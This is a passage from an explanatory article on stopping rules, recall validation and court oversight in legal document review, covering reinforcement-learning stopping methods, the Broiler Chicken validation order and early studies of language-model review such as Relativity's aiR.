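Researchers can replace a stopping formula with a program trained on past reviews whose right stopping points they know. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) describes one such program, GRLStop, which divides the ranked documents into 100 batches. After each batch, a small neural network outputs a decision to stop or continue, based on the share of relevant documents in each batch read so far, a classifier's estimates for the unread batches, and the recall goal.

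During training, the network earns a reward that depends on where it stops. If the goal falls at batch T of B, the total reward for stopping after batch i is

(i / T)ᵐ when i is at most T

((B − i) / (B − T))ⁿ when i is greater than T

The reward peaks at 1 when i equals T. The exponents m and n set the relative penalties for stopping early and late. If the goal is reached at batch 40 and both exponents are 1, stopping at batch 20 or batch 70 earns 0.5. With m = 4 and n = 0.25, stopping at batch 20 earns only 0.06, but stopping at batch 70 earns 0.84, so the network learns to read more than necessary.

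GRLStop reached a target of 80 percent recall on 94 percent of 34 topics in the Bush emails, after review of about 1 percent of the collection. On 30 medical literature reviews from 2018, its average recall was also about 80 percent, but it reached the target in only 63 percent of them. It often stopped closer to the ideal point than older rules did, but it has no statistical guarantee, and a lawyer would have trouble explaining a particular stopping decision to a judge.

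The legal test covered only two topics in a collection of 685,592 Enron emails. GRLStop found an average of 87 percent of the relevant emails after reading 3.5 percent of the collection. In a separate experiment without the classifier's estimates, the balanced setting stopped after 1 percent of the collection, with a recall of 50 percent. Changing only the exponents to favor recall raised it to 99.8 percent but required reading 20 percent of the collection, or about 137,000 emails. Two topics are too few to establish how well the system would work in lawsuits, but the results show that the person who chooses the exponents can greatly affect both recall and the amount of reading.

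Bin-Hezam and Stevenson suggest that medical reviewers will usually want high recall, while lawyers will want to stop close to the target recall to limit cost and unnecessary disclosure. That fairly describes what the party producing the documents wants, but the party requesting them would prefer high recall, as medical reviewers do.

### Whether more reading would change a decision

GRLStop and the older rules with a recall goal are all designed to find a fixed share of the relevant documents. Two studies from June 2026 instead examine whether the documents already read are enough to make a decision.

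*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this idea to medical reviews that combine all the available studies of a diagnostic test. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a test detects at least 75 percent of the patients who have a disease. Each relevant study the reviewer finds changes the estimated percentage and usually narrows its confidence interval. The reviewer stops when the whole interval lies above or below 75 percent.

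On 135 such questions, this rule led to the same answer as the full evidence 93 percent of the time. Reviewers read about 26 percent of the documents and found 42 percent of the relevant studies. An older rule in the same experiment, a version of the knee rule with a required slope ratio of 2, did better. Reviewers using it read about 25 percent of the documents, found 91 percent of the relevant studies, and reached the same answer as the full evidence 98 percent of the time. On a second question, about false alarms, the new rule required reading 15 percent of the documents, compared with 25 percent for the knee rule, and its answers matched the full evidence 97 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent.

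The new rule was better at identifying when the evidence was inconclusive. It stopped or continued appropriately in 80 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for that version of the knee rule. But it checks the interval after every relevant study and stops the first time the interval clears the threshold, so it is open to the same bias as repeated recall tests. Fletcher and Stevenson present it as a heuristic and have tested it only on diagnostic reviews.

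Their other study, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, adds the cost of reading. The reviewer continues only if

ρ × V > c

where c is the cost of reading the next document, ρ is the chance that it contains evidence bearing on the decision, and V is the value of knowing the right answer for certain. If the reviewer believes that the answer is yes with probability b, then

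V = min(b × D₁, (1 − b) × D₂)

where D₁ is how much better a right decision is than a wrong one if the answer is yes, and D₂ is the same difference if the answer is no.

For example, a patent lawyer wants to know whether an earlier document already describes a client's invention. One such document is enough to advise against filing. Suppose a wrong decision, whether to file or not to file, costs the client $100,000, and reading a document costs $50. At the start, the lawyer puts b, the chance that such a document exists, at 50 percent, so V is $50,000. If one exists, the top-ranked document has a 10 percent chance of being one. That makes ρ 5 percent and reading worth at most $2,500, so the lawyer reads it. After many irrelevant documents, b may have fallen to 2 percent and the 10 percent chance to 1 percent for the next document. Then V is $2,000, ρ is 0.02 percent, and reading is worth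 at most 40 cents, so the lawyer stops.

In a test on 1,000 patents, half of which had such earlier documents, one version of this rule required reading an average of 3.3 documents and led to the right decision 92 percent of the time. The guaranteed-recall rule from Lewis's group required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision. Fletcher and Stevenson scored their own rule far higher after subtracting a penalty for each document read, but the size of that penalty largely determined the result. They set it at 1/250 of the gain from a correct decision, so any rule that required reading more than 250 documents on average was bound to score below zero. With a tenth of that penalty, the guaranteed-recall rule would have scored slightly above zero.

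On the medical questions, their rules usually did better than the alternatives after costs. But when they assumed the reviewer would act on weak evidence, reading 100 documents and then stopping beat every other method.

### Whose benefit counts

Judges already ask whether further discovery is worth its cost when they apply the proportionality rule. A recall goal is a crude substitute for that judgment, because it treats every responsive document as equally important.

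Deciding whose benefit to count is difficult. A medical reviewer who stops too early may recommend a bad test, and a patent lawyer may give a client bad advice, so both have reason to value evidence that proves them wrong. In a lawsuit, the producing party does the reading, but its opponent uses the results. Suppose $10 million is at stake and an unread email would raise the plaintiff's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Finding it is worth about $2 million to the plaintiff and costs the defendant the same amount. A defendant that put its own interests into the formula would often conclude that it should stop before handing over anything damaging. Lewis and colleagues make the related point that a litigant that would like to produce nothing, but must produce 80 percent of the responsive documents, gains nothing from a review that finds 90 percent.

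A company reviewing studies of its own diagnostic test might face the same conflict and prefer to stop while the evidence looked good. But medical reviewers can usually write down their question before they start reading, and the studies they read measure roughly the same thing. A lawsuit may involve dozens of disputed facts, and a document can raise an issue that neither side had considered. Redundancy is also harder to judge in a lawsuit. Once a patent lawyer finds one earlier description of the invention, the others add little, but ten emails that repeat the same warning about a roof may show that ten people knew about the problem.

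A judge could set the formula's values instead of the defendant, but the judge has not read the documents either and would depend on the parties' estimates. The new methods are better suited to reviews where the people reading the documents also want the answer, as when a company investigates a complaint internally or a plaintiff's lawyers go through the documents they have received. When the defendant runs the search, a recall goal has the advantage that the defendant cannot lower it by arguing that the missing documents would not have helped the plaintiff.

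## Who can still check the result

A recall goal protects the requesting party only if someone can tell whether the review met it. The producing party's lawyers can check first, then the requesting party, then the judge. Each sees a different part of the collection.

### The producing party's own lawyers

In some reviews, these lawyers read every document before handing it over. In others, they hand over documents without reading them, as Progressive proposed to do with about 63,000 of its own.

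Reading documents before production gives the party another chance to leave some out. The case summary *Calhoun v. Google LLC (N.D. Cal. 2022)* describes a subpoena to the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which identified 6,322 responsive documents. Google then reviewed them and removed 6,232 as irrelevant, so the plaintiffs received 90. The court ordered Google to explain why it should not face sanctions.

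The lawyers also screen for privilege. They commonly search for the names of lawyers and law firms and then read the hits, because word counts alone don't reliably show which documents are privileged. The same paragraph of advice may be privileged in an email between client and lawyer, but not once the client forwards it to an outsider.

Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 2008, reduces the harm from mistakes in this screening. Under Rule 502(b), a party that accidentally produces a privileged document keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. The parties can still dispute whether the screening was careful enough. Rule 502(d) lets a judge avoid that dispute by ordering in advance that producing a document in the case does not give up the privilege, and the order also binds other federal and state courts.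 A party with such an order can more safely hand over documents that no lawyer has read.

A party that withholds privileged documents usually gives its opponent a list of them, called a privilege log, and the opponent can challenge each entry. Nobody lists the documents rejected as not responsive. The producing party's lawyers also have more reason to look carefully for privileged documents, because missing one hurts their client, while missing a responsive document may help. A lawyer then signs the response, often with only a vendor's report as evidence that the unread documents were classified correctly.

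### What the opponent sees

The requesting party reads what it receives and looks for gaps. A witness may mention a report that never arrived, or a reply may turn up without the message it answers. The party can notice a missing document only if something else points to it, so an email that nobody answered or remembers goes unnoticed.

The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs were to see much more, including the irrelevant documents that MSL used for training. Bauer notes in the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology* that Peck "highly recommend[ed]" such openness to other lawyers but later pointed out that he had not required it. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022), a study of how parties could abuse the software, reports that Judge Cote required it in the Federal Housing Finance Agency's litigation in July 2012. She gave the plaintiff full access to the seed set,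 except for privileged documents.

Judge Miller refused the same request in *Biomet* in August 2013. He held that the plaintiffs had no right to irrelevant or privileged documents, and that the Sedona Conference's calls for cooperation did not expand his powers. *"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery* (Weiner and Backhouse, 2019) relies on this ruling to argue that the federal rules never require a party to open its search process to its opponent. Weiner and Backhouse both practice at Littler Mendelson, a firm that defends employers.

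Their other main argument is that training choices are work product, or material a lawyer prepares for a case. The Supreme Court protected work product in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). If a lawyer picks forty emails as a seed set to teach the software what matters, the opponent could learn the lawyer's theory of the case from the selection. John Facciola, the judge who had called for expert evidence on search methods in *O'Keefe*, co-wrote a 2015 article on why seed sets may deserve this protection. The argument is weaker for a random training set, because no lawyer chose the documents. The way a lawyer codes them still shows how the lawyer reads the discovery request, but the opponent has a good reason to want to know that.

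In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a suit alleging that the city's affordable housing program discriminated against minority applicants, the court told the city to use TAR to speed up its production. The plaintiffs then complained that the city's lawyers had trained the software badly. The judge wrote that courts should not become "super-managers" of a party's internal review, and she refused to make the city reveal its cut-off or how many documents fell at each rank. But she examined the process privately and ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a sample of 300 non-privileged documents.

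Both sides in *FTC v. Uber* cited *Winfield* nine years later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had received about 18,000 documents, which Uber described as a quarter of the total. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the FTC multiplied by four to get an estimated total of 72,000, which it called "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that its one-quarter figure left out messages from the chat program Slack and that the total would be nearer 156,000. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10 percent of documents responsive. Uber attributed this rate to broad search terms, while the FTC argued that the reviewers were taking too narrow a view of what was responsive.

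Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson wrote on July 2, 2026, that nobody could settle the question "without data". He ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had coded as not responsive in the initial seed set. Uber objected that its coding was work product. Hixson answered that coding a document as responsive would then be work product too, and no review could ever lead to a production. This refutes the idea that revealing a coding decision always reveals strategy, but it doesn't by itself explain why an opponent should receive irrelevant documents, which the rules don't otherwise require a party to produce.

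A sample of 300 documents can reveal a serious problem of this kind. Suppose Uber's reviewers marked 10 percent of the seed set responsive, but 5 percent of the documents they rejected were also responsive. They would have missed nearly a third of the responsive documents, and the FTC could expect about 15 of them in its sample. But the sample tests only people's decisions about the first training documents and includes no documents that the software rejected on its own.

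The FTC also asked Hixson to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent. He refused because Uber had to finish its production in 11 days.

### The *Broiler Chicken* order

A judge can make the parties agree on a check before the review begins. The best-known example is *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), in which buyers accused US chicken producers of conspiring to raise prices. The order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sets out the whole procedure. Maura Grossman signed it as special master, an outside expert the court had appointed to handle such disputes.

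A party that chose TAR had to tell its opponents which software and vendor it would use, and describe in general terms how it would train the software, what it would leave out and how it would check quality. The opponents had seven days to raise concerns or suggest training examples, which the party could reject. It did not have to show them its own training documents.

Once the party believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to divide the collection into three groups (strata) and draw a random sample from each. The sample sizes below come from the order, and the other numbers are invented to show the calculation.

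| Stratum | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Read by a person and rejected | 90,000 | 500 | 15 | 2,700 |
| Excluded by the software, unread | 850,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 12,750 |

Each estimate is the size of the stratum multiplied by the responsive share of its sample. Recall is then

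54,000 / (54,000 + 2,700 + 12,750) = 78 percent

The second stratum makes this test stricter than a test of the software alone. Without it, estimated recall would be 81 percent, because the calculation would ignore responsive documents that human readers rejected. Landow's figure in *Global Aerospace* had this defect.

The party mixed the 3,000 sampled documents together and removed any sign of their stratum or earlier coding before a lawyer who knew the case coded them all again. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) cites a strong body of evidence that assessments made without this blinding are unreliable. But the order let the party choose a lawyer who had worked on the original review, so the new coding could repeat the same narrow reading of the request.

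The opponents and the special master received the recall estimate, a table showing how the lawyer had coded each of the 3,000 documents, and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the party had not already produced or identified for production. In the invented example, the opponents would receive up to 45 documents from the two rejected strata, but not the other 2,455, which the lawyer had confirmed as not responsive. Guha and colleagues report that the US Department of Justice's model agreements for antitrust investigations let the department review non-responsive documents. The department can therefore dispute the coding of those documents, while the chicken buyers had to rely on the other side's lawyer to code them correctly.

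Under the order, recall of about 70 to 80 percent was consistent with an adequate review, but was neither necessary nor sufficient. The content of the missed documents also mattered. If the unproduced documents still included a substantial number of responsive ones that were neither marginal nor duplicates, the party had to continue the review and repeat the validation as warranted. The two sides were to discuss the results, and if they disagreed, the special master would decide, subject to review by the judge.

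A bigger weakness is that the order measures recall only against the documents left after keywords and other filters, and assumes someone had already established that this collection was adequate. If a party's keywords had lost 39 percent of the responsive documents, the midpoint estimate for Biomet, it could report 78 percent recall under this formula when its whole process had found about 48 percent. The order gives some protection by letting opponents name a few people whose email they want the software to search without a keyword filter.

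The order also applied to parties that used no software. They had to sample 500 documents marked responsive and 2,500 that their reviewers had rejected, and calculate recall in the same way. Peck had worried in *Rio Tinto* that courts would measure TAR but not the older methods, and the order required both to be measured.

Weiner and Backhouse object that the order reverses the normal discovery process by making the producing party explain and prove its search before anyone has found a fault in it. They also complain that "your adversary determines when your review is complete", but this overlooks the special master's role. They are right that the federal rules do not mention recall or require statistics, and that the parties negotiated much of this procedure in a case about a market said to be worth over $30 billion a year. Few lawsuits could justify having a senior lawyer code 3,000 documents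 a second time.

Their own suggestion for a balanced protocol would bar the requesting party from seeking sanctions or more documents over anything the producing party did in keeping with it. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs had feared that an approved procedure would give MSL's lawyers "cover", and a clause like this would make that protection explicit.

Even the chicken buyers found that an agreed protocol could work against them. They noticed that three producers had withheld many email attachments as not responsive, and asked for the attachments and a change to an earlier protocol on electronic documents. According to Justia's *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert denied the motion in July, calling the protocol an imperfect compromise that was "good enough".

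### Recall on request

Two later California orders require much less detail but apply more widely. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), writers who accused OpenAI of copying their books could not agree with the company on how to validate its search. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the disputes included whether to measure recall or elusion and what sampling standard to use. The writers wanted 98 percent confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95 percent with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the writers' standard requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's requires 385.

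Magistrate Judge Robert Illman required each side to disclose how it validated its searches and what confidence level it used, but he did not choose between the two standards. A producing party also had to reveal its search terms, though Illman gave the opponent no say in choosing them because he expected the opponent's involvement to cause delay. If the opponent asked about validation, the producing party had to disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of responsive documents in the collection that its whole method had identified.

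In 2025, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California used nearly the same wording in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a copyright suit by visual artists against companies that make or use image generators. The companies had proposed a protocol for electronic documents that left out validation. Cisneros held that it was appropriate for such a protocol to "meaningfully address validation procedures". Each party had to check whether its production was missing relevant material, correct its process if necessary, and disclose end-to-end recall on request. Any party that wanted to use TAR also had to agree on a separate protocol or take the dispute to the court. Berman, in *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*, points out that the federal rules never mention such protocols, which gives judges a lot of freedom in writing them.

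The artists wanted the companies to disclose their search methods before using them. Cisneros called that timing an unnecessary restraint and instead required disclosure "at the appropriate time." An opponent needed a specific reason based on evidence to challenge a proposed search, but only had to review the production and ask to learn the recall figure.

This improves on *Da Silva Moore*, where the protocol provided for a final sample but did not entitle the plaintiffs to a recall figure. But neither order sets a minimum, specifies who must code the sample, or requires blind coding. Neither order specifies whether "the collection" includes documents that keywords have already removed.

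### The rule against discovery on discovery

Without an agreement or order of this kind, a party that wants to know how its opponent searched must overcome a general rule against discovery on discovery. The Sedona Conference's version requires "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" of a material failure. Courts follow the rule because facts about a search rarely bear on who should win, lawyers can use demands for them to run up the other side's costs, and each answer can start a new dispute.

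*Taylor v. Google* (2024), which concerned the preservation of chat messages rather than TAR, shows how demanding the test can be. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether Google had kept its witnesses' chats and when it had told the witnesses to stop deleting them. They pointed out that Google had produced only three chat messages and had failed to preserve chats in another case. One engineer had testified that he discussed network traffic, a relevant subject, with colleagues over chat. Google had not told him to preserve anything until the plaintiffs gave notice that they would question him.

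The court held that such discovery is "disfavored" unless the requesting party shows a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and that "mere speculation" about missing evidence is not enough. It accepted that the engineer probably had relevant information but found no evidence that his chats contained any. The plaintiffs had not asked him what he wrote in them. Berman (2024) thought their failure to explore the subject in depositions was almost enough to decide the motion.

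The ruling makes sense for a party that could have questioned the witness and did not. The test is harder to justify when software has set aside a million documents, because no witness can be questioned about what it missed. The best evidence of a deficiency is a sample of the documents the software set aside, known as the null set, but the requesting party has to show a deficiency before it can get that sample. In *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018), for example, a federal court in Utah refused to order disclosure of a party's TAR methods and results because the opponent could not name a specific fault in the production.

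Hixson avoided this circular problem in *Uber* by treating a suspiciously low response rate as reason enough for a small sample. Two days earlier, another magistrate judge in the same district had relied on *Taylor* in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* to refuse the plaintiffs any elusion figures. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the contrast partly to the protocol that the parties in *Schulte* had agreed to. An opponent who wants a recall figure should therefore make sure the protocol requires one from the start.

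### Tilting a review without lying

Cormack and Grossman wrote in 2015 that a reviewer working against an opponent may have "limited incentive to conduct the best possible search". A party that trains the software, decides when to stop and measures the result can act on that incentive at every stage. Its lawyers can read an ambiguous request narrowly, train the software on the departments they know best, and stop at the first figure that looks acceptable. They can then have a colleague who shares their reading of the request code the final sample. They could give an innocent explanation for each of these choices without making a false statement to the court.

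Guha and colleagues examined the process for weak points, as security researchers do with computer systems, and found six. Some involve dishonesty, such as altering a document so that the software consistently misjudges it. Others could happen by accident, such as a seed set that leaves out all the messages from one mailing list. A company that is often in court can also test algorithms on its old cases, learn which ones do badly on which kinds of document, and choose accordingly.

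Hidden stratification, in which a classifier does poorly on one kind of document, is the weakness hardest to see in an overall recall figure. Suppose a plaintiff requests sales reports and complaints about safety. The collection holds 900 responsive sales reports and 100 responsive complaints, and the defendant trains one classifier for both requests. The classifier finds 860 of the reports and 10 of the complaints. Overall recall is 87 percent, well above the usual goal, but the defendant has produced only a tenth of the complaints. An honest party could make this mistake without noticing. Calculating recall separately for each request would expose the problem, but measuring it for the rare complaints would require a much larger random sample.

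Guha and colleagues give three reasons why such abuse could be worse than the older kind. One bad decision in training affects millions of documents, fewer people are in a position to notice, and judges may trust a process that looks objective. But they conclude that the danger is "possible but narrower than expected", because deliberate sabotage is already punishable, and depositions and good validation would often reveal it or limit the damage. They list what could go wrong but do not show how often parties do any of it.

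### Who can afford to object

Using these checks takes money and expertise. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) describes why wealthy litigants who are often in court tend to do better than people who sue once. They have specialists at hand, spread their costs over many cases, and can afford to pursue a favorable rule even when it matters little in the current case. An individual plaintiff suing a large company would have to argue about confidence intervals against an opponent with these advantages. Plaintiffs have also been winning less often, from 70 percent of the civil cases that federal courts decided by judgment in 1985 to 40 percent or less in recent decades. This decline does not show that discovery software hurt them, since many other things changed and most cases settle before judgment.

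Endo (2018) argues in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* that a court's decision is legitimate partly because the people affected can understand the process and take part in it. However accurate it is, predictive coding gives no reasons connected to the issues in the case, so a litigant must either hire an expert or trust the software without understanding it. Endo thinks judges have mostly overlooked this problem because the early cases involved rich companies with experts on both sides. He wants them to weigh the loss of participation explicitly when they decide whether the software is fair.

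Endo's example is one employee suing a multinational for discrimination. Corporate workers send or receive more than a hundred emails a day, so three supervisors accumulate over 100,000 in a year. An expert on the software could cost more than the claim is worth. He recognizes that the software could also save such a case, because without it a judge might decide that searching so many emails was disproportionate.

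Requesting parties never had much part in the other side's manual review either. They did not watch the contract lawyers work or see the documents those lawyers rejected. Endo's point is stronger when machine review is compared with keyword search. A plaintiff without an expert can read a list of search terms and object that it omits "maternity", but could not make that kind of objection by looking at a classifier's 20,000 weights.

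### How open the older methods were

A judge can punish serious abuse whatever the method. Guha and colleagues cite a party that had deleted thousands of emails to keep them from its opponent, and another that had failed, perhaps honestly, to search a database it should have known about. A named lawyer signs each response, so a client who wants to cheat must get that lawyer's help or deceive them. But a narrow reading of a request usually falls in a gray area that judges do not punish. Sanctions for incomplete production are rare, and Guha and colleagues suggest this may be because nobody can reliably measure compliance. The rarity of sanctions is therefore weak evidence that parties behave well.

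People cheated and made the same honest mistakes without machine learning, which is the best reply to the worry about gaming. In 2021, families of children killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting complained that the gun maker Remington had sent them more than 18,000 random cartoons, along with pictures of people riding go-karts, instead of the documents they wanted. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) recounts that the lawyer Jason Baron used the phrase "dark matter" of discovery for the relevant documents that keyword searches missed. The profession had no way to measure how well any search method worked, so he asked Ellen Voorhees, who ran TREC, whether TREC could test them.

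The Future Society and IEEE add that a party using TAR often has to defend positions that "would never be questioned in the absence of TAR", such as its refusal to show irrelevant documents. This is unfair if the aim is to treat all methods alike, but the disparity could equally be a reason to ask more of other review methods, as the *Broiler Chicken* order did.

Guha and colleagues warn against idealizing the time when lawyers searched in private and measured nothing. They think software can make discovery easier to supervise, because a court can require the same tests in every case. Mistakes may also be easier to correct. Hixson noted that if the sample showed Uber had trained its software badly, he could order the company to retrain it. A retrained classifier can rescore an entire collection, whereas if Verizon's 225 lawyers had misread the Department of Justice's request, someone would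 have had to read the documents again.

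## When a language model makes the final call

Judge Hixson could order Uber to retrain its software because Uber's reviewers had trained it on documents they coded. Generative AI review has no such training set. A lawyer writes instructions, called a prompt, and a large language model applies them to each document. In May 2026, LinkedIn told its opponents in an antitrust case that such a model would decide which documents were responsive, and that people would check only samples of its decisions.

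### Instructions in place of examples

The prompt describes the case and sets out what counts as responsive. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), a law firm's guide for corporate clients, explains that lawyers can take most of the prompt from the written protocol they would otherwise give to human reviewers. In *Beyond the Bar*, Reff, Traylor and colleagues tested an early prototype in a live case, giving the language model the same protocol that a human review team would receive. Most of these researchers worked for Relativity, which sells review software.

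Before the main review, lawyers test the prompt on a sample that people have coded, revise it based on the disagreements and test it again. They then apply the final version to the whole collection. Quinn Emanuel stresses that nothing improves after that point. Continuous active learning retrains on each batch, but a prompt that wrongly excludes invoices will keep excluding them unless someone notices and starts again.

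Relativity's aiR for Review uses an OpenAI model hosted on Microsoft's cloud service. For each document, it returns a recommendation, quoted passages and a written rationale, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. Berman and colleagues report that it also gives a score and a note on what assumptions or further facts might reverse the recommendation.

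In the hangar case, the word-counting classifier gave a low rank to the email that read "It gave way exactly where you said it would". A language model told that the dispute is about a collapsed roof might connect "it gave way" with the collapse and point out that the writer seems to recall a prediction. The lawyers would not first need to find and code a similar email.

Quinn Emanuel tells lawyers to plan a separate review for images, audio, spreadsheets and other files the model cannot process well, and to have people judge borderline documents with the help of active learning.

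### What a stated reason can show

Mistakes are easier to diagnose when the model gives a readable reason for its decision. If it rejects an email because "the sender is discussing a different building", a lawyer can check the email to see whether that is true. If the prompt caused the mistake, the lawyer can rewrite the prompt. With the older software, the only explanation was thousands of word weights.

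The model's explanation is generated text, and a plausible reason doesn't prove that the model reached its verdict that way. A reader can check only whether the quotation is real and supports the conclusion. To find out whether a passage affected the verdict, someone would have to remove it and run the document again. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, cites Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows the model looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted it correctly.

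The reason a model gives for its answer also does not show that the same prompt would produce the same answer twice. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and the company hosting the model may replace it with a newer version. Quinn Emanuel lists consistency as an advantage of generative AI but gives no measurements.

Researchers can measure whether a model makes the same decisions each time. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), a study from medical and scientific reviewing, describes a model that decided which of 8,277 studies to include in a review. Its decisions were identical at three temperature settings, though often wrong by the human coder's standard. The model caught 91 percent of the studies the coder had included, but fewer than 3 percent of its selections were on the coder's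 list. The study's model had been trained on human decisions, so a model working only from a prompt might be less stable. A party could test its own model by running a few thousand documents through it twice.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and three colleagues published the most detailed comparison with older methods, for the law firm Redgrave. They compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt. The documents are public because of the opioid litigation. A document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

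In one review, aiR applied a prompt. In the other, 24 people coded documents in the order set by Relativity's older active learning software. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review and marked 73 responsive. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| In the sample of 1,000 | aiR | 24 reviewers with active learning |
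|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Correctly, according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |
| Elusion | 1.2% | 3.0% |

In *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, Keeling reports that aiR took about 18 hours of lawyers' time and the human review took about 1,123. He calls this a 98 percent reduction. The comparison is fair if the party hands over whatever aiR marks responsive. If lawyers read those roughly 10,000 documents first, as many would, the reading would add 250 to 330 hours at the human team's pace of 31 to 40 documents an hour. That would cut the saving to around 70 to 75 percent.

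Relativity had a stake in the result. Cimplifi, a company in the discovery business, also supported the study, though it describes itself as a neutral participant in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). But Redgrave gave the data to two likely critics, Cormack and Grossman, who published their own analysis in October.

Cormack and Grossman objected that a document counted as found by the human review only if the older software put it forward and a reviewer agreed, while for aiR the software's decision was enough. When they applied the reviewers' decisions to both, recall was 64 percent for the older software and about 60 percent for aiR. When they ignored the reviewers' decisions, recall was 97 percent for the older software and 88 percent for aiR.

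The first comparison is useful because it shows that the reviewers, not the older software, lost most of the missing documents. The second makes the older software look better than it was, because the software had put forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. A party that handed over three-quarters of its files would naturally reach high recall. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that most people would consider such a review disproportionate.

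A stronger competitor to aiR is the classifier Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, which roughly matched aiR. Coding 2,000 documents at the reviewers' pace takes 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for aiR, but cheaper staff can do it. Cormack and Grossman could not compare total costs because Relativity would not tell them what it charges for heavy use. They also point out that their classifier lets a party choose any balance between recall and precision, while aiR offered only two usable cut-offs, one that included documents it rated marginal and one that excluded them.

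The 88 percent recall came from the looser cut-off. At the stricter one, aiR agreed with the expert more closely than any other method in the study, with an overlap of 42 percent, compared with 36 percent for Cormack and Grossman's classifier and 32 percent for the human reviewers. The sample was small enough that chance could explain these gaps, but they give some support to the idea that a model can apply a difficult legal test from instructions alone.

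The study covers one case and one attempt at writing a prompt, and Redgrave has kept the prompt confidential. Cormack and Grossman add that the opioid litigation received so much press coverage that the results may not carry over to an obscure dispute. A language model may have learned about Mallinckrodt from that coverage before it was given the prompt.

### When the expert changed his mind

After the blind review, Redgrave's researchers showed the expert 151 documents that he had rejected but aiR had marked responsive, this time with aiR's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline. Keeling presents this as evidence that AI can help an expert find responsive documents he missed.

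Cameron, an analyst and academic, views the test less favorably. No second expert ruled on the ten documents, so nobody knows whether aiR's reasons were correct or only persuasive. Nobody used aiR's reasoning to challenge documents the expert had accepted, either. Cameron sees a danger of automation bias, the tendency to check something less carefully because it looks polished.

There was also no comparison with an expert who simply reread the documents. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier test in which a state archivist judged the same documents twice, with an overlap of 60 to 81 percent. The overlap between the Redgrave expert's old and new lists was 73 out of 83, or 88 percent, so he might have changed ten of the 151 without the software. Even if all ten changes were right, they would raise aiR's recall only from 88 to 89 percent and its precision from 29 to 33.

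Cameron's most important observation is that the human review found an estimated 64 percent of the responsive material, although its own quality check, a standard sample of the documents set aside, had indicated that it found all of it. The 64 percent estimate came from a random sample of the whole collection. The quality check missed documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, a group that the *Broiler Chicken* order required parties to sample separately. Lawyers who check an AI's classifications could create a similar gap if they see its reasons before they decide.

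### Other measurements

Other published results provide less evidence of how generative AI compares with older software. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past case, using the original human coding as the standard. Their draft reported 89 percent recall and 85 percent precision, but the published version reported recall of 83.9 percent. Results varied by type of document and were more mixed when aiR sorted documents by legal issue.

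The precision is nearly three times the 29 percent in the opioid documents. This difference isn't evidence that the tool improved or declined, because the documents, the legal test and the people who set the standard all differed, and precision depends heavily on how many responsive documents a collection contains.

In *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*, the vendor Everlaw tested its tool on four sets of documents that people had reviewed in real cases. Everlaw reports that the tool was about as accurate as human reviewers generally. The title's claim that the tool surpasses humans is based on the one set that allowed a direct comparison, where its recall was 36 percent better than first-level reviewers'.

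### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

The first ruling on this kind of review came in a suit by subscribers to LinkedIn Premium, who alleged that LinkedIn had monopolized professional social networking and overcharged them. The parties' protocol for electronic documents required each side to disclose whether it would use TAR to filter out documents. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn disclosed that it would use aiR and listed 25 search strings it would run first. Those searches left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

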